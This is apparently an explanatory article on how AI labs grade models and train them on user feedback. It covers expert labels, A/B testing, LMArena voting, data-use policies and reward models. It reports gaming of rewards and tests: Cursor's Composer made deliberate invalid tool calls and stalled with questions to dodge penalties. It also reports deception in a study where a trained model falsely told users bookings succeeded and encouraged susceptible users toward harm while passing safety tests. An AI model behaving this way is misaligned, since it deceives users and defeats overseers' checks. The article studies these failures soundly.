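A grader's blind spot does more damage in training than in a one-off test, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the grader overrates. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI graded the model, but it is consistent with over-optimisation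 against a model's grades.

### When the model is better than the expert

Independent human labels are useful only if they are correct, and on some tasks the model being trained is now right more often than the available experts. Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers correctly 95% of the time, an expert does so 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert will reject 18.5% of the model's answers. In 14.25% of all cases the model is right and the expert is wrong, so about 77% of the rejections are mistakes.

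The expert's labels can still be used to rank models. This model would score 81.5% against them, and a model only as accurate as the expert would score 74.5%. But a perfect model would score only 85%, while one that reproduced all the expert's mistakes would score 100%. If those mistakes follow a pattern, such as an outdated dose, the model will learn them in training, and any gain in its score above 85% will make it less accurate.

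In a growing number of cases, people struggle to improve or check a model's work. When physicians edited the answers that OpenAI's April 2025 models gave to health questions, they could no longer improve them. Raters also marked faulty ChatGPT training data as flawless, though not necessarily out of carelessness, since finding a subtle error can take more skill than writing an ordinary answer.

AI can assist raters by giving them help that is easier to check than the answer itself. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of raters who could not read it. The raters picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, the models could quote the story, and the raters could see which quotations were genuine. A physician judging an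 argument for an untested treatment would have no similar way to check the debaters' claims.

Measuring outcomes avoids relying on expert opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the results of experiments that models and 24 human experts designed for eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise ways of reducing failures such as deception in a small model. AI agents working on the same benchmarks found better methods.

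So a model can be good at research even if it fails to predict which proposals researchers like, because the researchers' preferences are themselves only forecasts. But the three tests used different models and tasks, and the successes came on problems where results could be measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose such problems partly for safety. An automated researcher's errors can go unnoticed when only human judgement is available to check its work.

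### How many human labels a grader needs

Even a good model grader needs some labels from people who have not seen its verdicts, but a small set of labels can establish little. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), two people labelled 40 messages between them and agreed with the model graders on 33 (82.5%). With so few messages, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 92.5%. In one category, they agreed on only 4 of 7 messages.

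Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many AI ratings with a few trusted human ratings. Suppose an AI grader passes 80% of 10,000 medical answers. Physicians check a random sample of 200, of which the grader passed 160. They fail 25 of those 160 and pass 5 that the grader failed, so they pass 140 in total, or 70%. The grader's pass rate on the sample was 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 70%.

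This estimate is about as precise as one based on 300 physician verdicts and no grader, so the grader has saved a third of the physicians' work. The saving is small for 10,000 grader verdicts because the precision depends mostly on how often the grader disagrees with the physicians. A grader that disagreed with them less often would save more. The lab also has to repeat the check as the model changes, just as it has to keep retraining a reward model.

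The correction also relies on the physicians being right, so it can't reveal a mistake they share with the grader. Patients' later outcomes could reveal one, as could a pharmacist who knows a newer guideline.

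## What labs learn from users and how they collect it

Users can learn how an answer turned out, but most never tell the lab. Labs therefore rely on what a few users report and what can be inferred from everyone else's behaviour.

### The signals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records what someone thought of an answer just after reading it. These ratings are usually rare because giving one takes effort and does little for the user. They also come too early to catch many mistakes. Someone who asks about a tight chest, for example, would rate a reassuring reply hours before they could learn that it was wrong. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was false, too long or a refusal. Developers can get more ratings by asking for them, as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did in 2025 with a scale from 1 to 3, but some people will press any button to dismiss the question.

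When a product shows two answers side by side, the same person judges both by the same standard, which thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can't guarantee. The developer also controls how often users see these comparisons. But users who wanted one answer have to read two, so some will skim or choose at random.

Written reports take users the most effort and give labs the most information about what went wrong. A careful description of a wrong drug dose in a model's answer can lead engineers to a fault that affects thousands of people. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a fault is, because one popular post about it can prompt hundreds of reports.

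People complain or correct the model in their next message because they still want a better answer, so this feedback is much easier to get. It is also ambiguous, since "Make it shorter" may be a criticism or a wish the user hadn't mentioned. Users also sometimes tell a model it is wrong when it was right.

If someone accepts a code change and still has it a week later, it was probably useful. Coding and writing tools can record this continuously, but advice often produces nothing that a user would copy or keep. Someone who calls an ambulance after reading a model's advice, for example, has no reason to copy the reply. Copying and keeping can also mislead, because people copy text to check it elsewhere and keep code with flaws they haven't noticed.

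A developer can count return visits for every account, but these reflect the whole product, including its price and speed, as well as the user's habits. Someone may also come back because the first answer failed. Cancelling a subscription is a more deliberate judgement, but only paying customers can do it, and they often do it long after the answers that annoyed them. Others cancel because they have finished the project they subscribed for.

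### Who clicks

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 90% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the lab gets 90 positive clicks and 40 negative ones, so only 69% of the clicks are positive. This is selection bias, which arises when the people who give feedback differ from those who don't.

The lab could still use the clicks to compare versions if the bias stayed the same, but a new version can change who clicks. Suppose the new version flatters people, and satisfied users click twice as often, but the share of users who are satisfied falls to 85%. The lab gets 170 positive clicks and 60 negative ones, so the positive share rises to 74% even though the model has got worse.

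Collecting more clicks wouldn't correct this. It would be better to survey a random sample of users and follow up with those who don't reply. Some people still won't answer, and they may differ from those who do, but answers from half of a random sample are much better evidence than clicks from the 2% or so who volunteered.

### How an A/B test works

An A/B test can avoid some of this bias by measuring the behaviour of everyone in two randomly chosen groups. Suppose a lab has trained a chatbot to give shorter medical answers. Before the test, the lab chooses one main metric, such as the share of users who return the following week, and decides how large a change would matter. It then assigns each user at random to the old or new version and keeps them there. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, health and other traits, so the new version probably caused any difference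 too large to be due to chance.

Smaller changes take more users to detect. A common rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none:

users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If 40% of users normally return, the lab needs about 38,400 people in each group to detect a change of one percentage point, and about 153,600 to detect half a point. A popular chatbot has enough users for this, but a specialised medical product may not.

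The lab should wait until the planned end of the test before judging the results. If it checks the results five times and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. If it looks at 20 unrelated metrics, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem significant by luck.

A test should cover whole weeks, because people ask different things on workdays and weekends. It should also run long enough for novelty to wear off, since a new style that pleases users for three days may irritate them by the third week. Meta's week-long tests of its chat characters were too short to detect that. A week is also too short to measure cancellations when customers pay by the month. But a lab that waits three months may have a newer model ready before the test ends.

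The metric is the hardest choice. If people send fewer messages when answers are shorter, those answers may have settled their questions or driven them away. A reply that gets a man with a tight chest to hospital ends the conversation, while one that discusses heartburn could keep him typing for an hour. The lab needs another check, such as physicians' ratings of a random sample of answers from each group, and must be willing to cancel the release if those ratings fall. Otherwise it may release a model that users like but that serves them badly, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

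### Repeated testing as optimisation

In late 2025, one critic argued that A/B testing is a form of optimisation. Developers constantly change their chatbots and coding tools, and a change meant for one kind of request often affects others. If a company keeps only the changes that bring more users back, the product will gradually get better at bringing users back, even if nobody trained it to. The process resembles evolution, with updates in place of mutations, and reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each update released and 0 for each one rejected.

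Making answers more helpful would bring people back, but it is hard. It may be easier to make a model that agrees with its users, ends every reply by suggesting another question, avoids admitting ignorance or encourages people to treat it as a friend.

The critic didn't think such testing had played a major role in shaping models so far, because a decision to release or reject an update provides only one bit of information. By that measure, tests of Meta's 15 chat-character models would have provided about 15 bits, while the reward model for InstructGPT learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The estimate seems reasonable for tests that only approve or reject finished updates. User feedback can have a much larger effect when a company uses test results to decide what to build next, or trains on engagement directly, as Meta did. The critic expected testing to become more important,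 partly because OpenAI had bought the testing company Statsig that September.

### Feedback inside conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied what people write after an unsatisfactory answer, using two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in return for sharing their conversations.

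The researchers labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for something missing, such as axis labels on a chart. By this definition, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback. From the fifth message on, nearly all messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

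These rates overstate how often users are unhappy. The definition is broad, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study's collection of feedback examples. People who got what they wanted from the first answer and left never wrote a second message.

Praise was rare, and some of it was an unreliable sign of quality. In LMSYS, people trying to get around a model's safety rules often praised it to encourage it to continue. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they don't explain the complaints.

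Reading every conversation would be impractical, so the team had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback. Two researchers had agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. On full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations with apparent complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each original request. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the rejected answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, and used answers to randomly chosen requests for comparison. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench's are longer and more complex. The WildChat data gave these scores:

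| What the new answers were based on | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, plus the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the harder ones. The results were similar with the LMSYS data, except that Mistral did not improve on MT-Bench.

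The researchers suggest that targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks. Their other hypothesis is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may stop following instructions closely. The second explanation fits the training data better. The new answers addressed complaints that the original requests didn't hint at, so the models learned to add things nobody had asked for. When a reward model compared answers to the LMSYS requests without being given the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time. Even when it was given the complaint, it preferred that answer 48% of the time. Many of the apparent complaints were also probably detection errors.

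### Public votes on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or call a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. By May 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena.

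The voters are volunteers, and they may not check the facts. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human ratings to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Surge also describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that, when asked the time, replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of answering. Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025).

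Later that April, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of favouring large companies. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions anonymously in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer could test several versions this way, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores private.

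Choosing the highest of several scores gives an inflated result even if the models are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 identical copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the advantage but gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 for 20 versions in another.

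Large companies also got more data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected even that to disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that Arena Hard uses a language model rather than people to judge answers.

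Arena is right that new votes would correct a lucky score, and a model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of the time. But a developer that tests 27 different versions also learns which style voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Arena considers this gain a real improvement, which it is if the developer wants to please Arena's voters, but the Maverick example suggests that it may not make the model more useful. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply ignored that developers could select their best score.

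LMArena changed its policy in May 2025. If a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score now stays provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind its public leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit each developer to about three versions at a time, but it still allowed developers to test several versions and keep the scores private.

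Since April 2026, Arena has required developers who want a score ready for a model's launch to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ, a rule that addresses what Meta did with Maverick. Arena has also begun to score AI agents on what they do as well as on votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one measure based on how often an agent's commands fail. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year, so Arena may now have to enforce its rules against its own customers.

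### What companies may use for training

Companies' rules on training with user data differ most for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn it off without losing their chat history. Since October 2025, Anthropic has required users to choose whether to allow training on their data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, ties training to the Keep activity setting. Gemini saves activity by default, according to HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*.

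| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | On by default | User must choose | On by default |
| What a feedback click can release after opting out | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats |
| Training on business customers' chats | Off by default | Off by default | Off for paid plans |
| How long the company keeps chats or training data | No fixed limit for training data | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep activity off |

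At all three companies, clicking a feedback button can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that even after a user opts out, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation. If the man with the tight chest had listed his medicines twenty messages earlier, his click would let OpenAI train on that list too.

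Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and removes the user's identity before using it. Anthropic leaves out files from connected services unless the user pasted their contents into the chat. When the Keep activity setting is off, feedback to Google can share more, including uploads and connected-app data from the last 24 hours of chats. Trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

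Business customers have more control. Anthropic can train on their chats if someone clicks a feedback button, but an organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the button. A company that builds on OpenAI's models has to enable feedback sharing before its staff can send feedback from the Playground, OpenAI's site for trying out the models. The November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* excludes paid plans' data from product improvement, but allows training on data from the free Starter Edition unless the customer opts out.

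There are other exceptions. OpenAI may train on personal accounts' sessions in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme even when the training setting is off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. All three companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from ordinary training, although Google may train on one if the user submits feedback on it.

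Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove it from a lab's data or models. Anthropic keeps deleted chats out of future training, but it can't remove them from models it has already trained and doesn't remove them from training already under way. Google keeps chats its reviewers have read even after users delete their activity, as Notebookcheck notes.

These rules affect which users a model can learn from. A patient with a free account contributes data by default at OpenAI and Google, while a physician using a hospital's business account normally doesn't. Labs may therefore have plenty of feedback from patients and little from the clinicians who could tell them whether the advice was right.

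## Training models on user feedback

In the simplest method of training on user feedback, a developer trains one model to estimate how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up or a heart, then uses that estimate as a reward to train a second model. More direct methods learn from the wording of the user's next message, or update the model within hours of the conversation.

### Hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users give by holding down on a message and choosing the emoji. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, but the chatbot has so many users that this is still plenty of data.

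The team wanted a signal that was common enough, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. After controlling for first-day usage, they found that users' odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so a model that attracts more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

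Meta then trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million answers to predict whether an answer had received a heart. Its input was up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt and the answer. The team raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10% so that the model had enough examples to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. None of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate for a model trained to maximise them.

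For the training itself, Meta combined P[Love] with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own set of prompts. The language model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta then compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

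| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a 9.7% increase means about 97 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent. Meta had assigned each user to one version, and a single user can give many hearts. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger.

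Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model had learned to say goodbye, a sign that a conversation had gone well, regardless of how the conversation had actually gone.

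P[Love] also penalised correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an answer that turns them down. Filtering out some of these examples barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, like a gate in a rubric, but had not yet tried this. The thumbs data in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had the same weakness as hearts, because both record what people enjoy at the time.

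### Which users' choices to trust

A choice between two answers is easier to interpret than a heart, but some users click at random. A developer can't catch them with golden questions, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li instead look at how often each user prefers the stronger of two models, and assume:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Here m is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answer, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, a half-attentive user 65%, and one who clicks at random 50%.

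Like Dawid and Skene's method, the algorithm alternates between two estimates until they stabilize. Here, it estimates how attentive each user is and how attentiveness varies among users. The developer then trains only on choices from users whose estimated attentiveness is above some threshold. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained model in their experiments.

It takes a fair number of choices to tell whether a user is attentive. Suppose half the users click at random and the other half are fully attentive, picking the stronger model with probability m = 0.8. A user who picks the stronger model 15 times out of 20 then has a 92% chance of being attentive. For a user who picks it three times out of four, the chance is only 62%, and many users will never see more than a few comparisons.

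The formula also gives the lowest possible attentiveness to a user who consistently prefers the weaker model's plainer answers, even if the reason is unusual taste rather than carelessness. The simplest version assumes that m is the same for everybody, so its estimates are also wrong for people who mostly ask about subjects on which the two models are equally good. If physicians using a general chatbot prefer the short answers that most users reject, the filter will discard the choices that the lab most needs. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if the physicians ended up in a group of their own.

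### Labels from the next message

Most users never click a feedback button, but many write another message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on these follow-ups, taken from the public WildChat conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues had found feedback in most of the WildChat messages they labelled, but they counted any rephrased request as feedback.

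The researchers had a language model sort the follow-ups into five levels: outright rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engaged follow-up and explicit satisfaction. They told it to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong. Because praise was rare, they also counted neutral messages as positive if they were close to a positive one on the same topic, which added about 12,310 examples. They checked 20 of these by hand and found that the positive label was right for 18. They dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples in four levels.

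The reward model estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction is above each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Developers can compare these scores across conversations because each one estimates a user's satisfaction on a fixed scale, whereas a Bradley–Terry score means little outside its own prompt.

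On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may have the more impressive style, the larger of the two WildReward models picked the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. But their model did worse than most of the others on RewardBench, a more general test, scoring 86.0% against the leader's 95.1%. With the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

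Complaints about refusals were a problem here too. If a model rightly declines to help with something dangerous and the user objects, the label counts against the refusal. The researchers had a language model re-examine the negative examples, and it found 572 unjustified complaints, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Correcting them changed the smaller reward model dramatically:

| Training data | Prefers a correct refusal to a harmful answer | Prefers a helpful answer to a needless refusal |
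|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

So the corrections taught the model to favor refusals, including too many refusals of harmless requests. Some of the difference may come from retraining on slightly different data, since leaving out the extra positive examples also lowered the first figure, to 68.3%. Meta's filter had achieved much less, possibly because Meta only removed misleading examples, while Peng and colleagues corrected the labels and so kept examples of refusals that deserved a good score.

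### Learning from a change in probability

Turning a message into a level of satisfaction throws away most of what the user wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by using neither labels nor a reward model. They start from the observation that a model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's complaint. Their method measures how reading the complaint changes the model's probability of writing each token of its original answer:

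signal for token i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the user's request, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token in question, and y_<i is the tokens before it. The denominator is the token's ordinary probability. To get the numerator, the researchers add the user's next message to the prompt as a hint and have the same model recalculate that probability, so the model doesn't have to write a second answer. Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

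In one example, a user tells the model to answer yes or no and asks whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that adding this reply to the prompt lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 3% and raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 77%. The training signal for the comma is then log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, while the signal for "YES" is only about +0.1. The model learns to stop after the first word, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

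The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They also tried 14,000 conversations chosen at random. AlpacaEval has a language model compare answers, IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard cover mathematics and coding:

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts |
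|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model to imitate the answers in the data, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. But the smaller model's decline on hard prompts resembles the mixed results Liu and colleagues got from user complaints in WildChat and LMSYS. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model is good at interpreting what users write.

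If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a request for 27 × 4 after the model drafts an email, the training signal is close to zero. This protects the model from noise, but it leaves mistakes uncorrected if nobody mentions them. The method also doesn't distinguish fair complaints from unfair ones. If a user objects to a correct refusal and the model tends to give in, training will make the refusal less likely. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the hint, so that the model reads the complaint more critically.

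In tests with simulated users, the method also adapted a model to a single user's taste. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the new model's answers more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the change.

### Composer and its live users

Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name, trains its coding model Composer on what developers do with the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's parameters, runs tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it.

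Because of this speed, the feedback always concerns the current version of the model or one very close to it, so it doesn't go out of date as the comparisons for Meta's chat characters did. Live training also avoids simulating the user, which Jackson and colleagues consider much harder than simulating a computer.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, Cursor found that:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
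| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor's post doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. The faster responses may also explain some of the drop in complaints, since people are more patient with a faster tool. Still, an edit that users keep in their code is better evidence of a good response than a heart reaction.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, trying a task that Composer completes 20% of the time scores −0.6 on average, while making an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

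In the other reward hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

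Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and the reward reflects their objections. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions through its monitoring.

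Live training also has practical limits. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano called it "pretty inefficient" and said it can't create a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the infrastructure, pointed out that a simulation can give a model 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a live user provides one. A developer can tell from many attempts whether a failure was typical or unlucky, but a single poor result may only mean that the task was hard. Cursor therefore does most of its reinforcement learning in simulation and adds live training afterwards.

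Cursor's later releases changed the training method but added little evidence about how well it works. i-SCOOP reports that for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserted a hint at the point where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of available tools after it had called one that didn't exist. Cursor then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's complaint similarly, but in Cursor's method the training process supplies the hint. Cursor also trained Grok 4.5, a joint project with the AI developer SpaceXAI, on trillions of tokens of data that included developers' interactions with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports benchmark scores for a newer model, but no new results from live training.

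### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Composer's hacks mostly wasted developers' time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on approval could produce much more harmful behavior. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model again.

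In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. They rated the model poorly when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it was telling them that the booking had gone through. In another set, users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging them, and it learned to do so.

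Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's results on the safety tests but had little effect on the chatbot therapist, even when the safety data made up much of the training set. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such questions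 are harder for a filter to catch because a helpful assistant might ask them too.

Another family of models, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour when trained with the same simulated users. The researchers had designed those users to reward harm, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. In Meta's live test, training on hearts from real users led to excessive cheerfulness and goodbyes rather than lies. But Meta also trained for helpfulness and safety, and a few hundred susceptible people would barely affect its averages.

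### When a small model improves and when it decays

A customer can also reward a failure without being manipulated. In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp studied small models that work during the day and learn from their own attempts at night. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and was fine-tuned on the attempts that a judge considered good enough. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of up to a year, all with simulated users.

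In most of the simulations, the model shopped in an online store. When its work was judged by the true outcome, its score on a fixed test rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second. Showing it the user's reaction before it judged didn't help. In simulations that lasted a year, models that judged their work this way peaked at 52 around the sixth day and finished at 5.

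Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret users' reactions. It read only the user's request and reaction, and didn't change during the simulation. The first version, trained mainly on the dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat, interpreted "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version, trained on more varied reactions, still made this mistake. Three of the five shopping models trained with it collapsed after the first night because each had learned from one to three polite farewells that it mistook for praise after a failed attempt.

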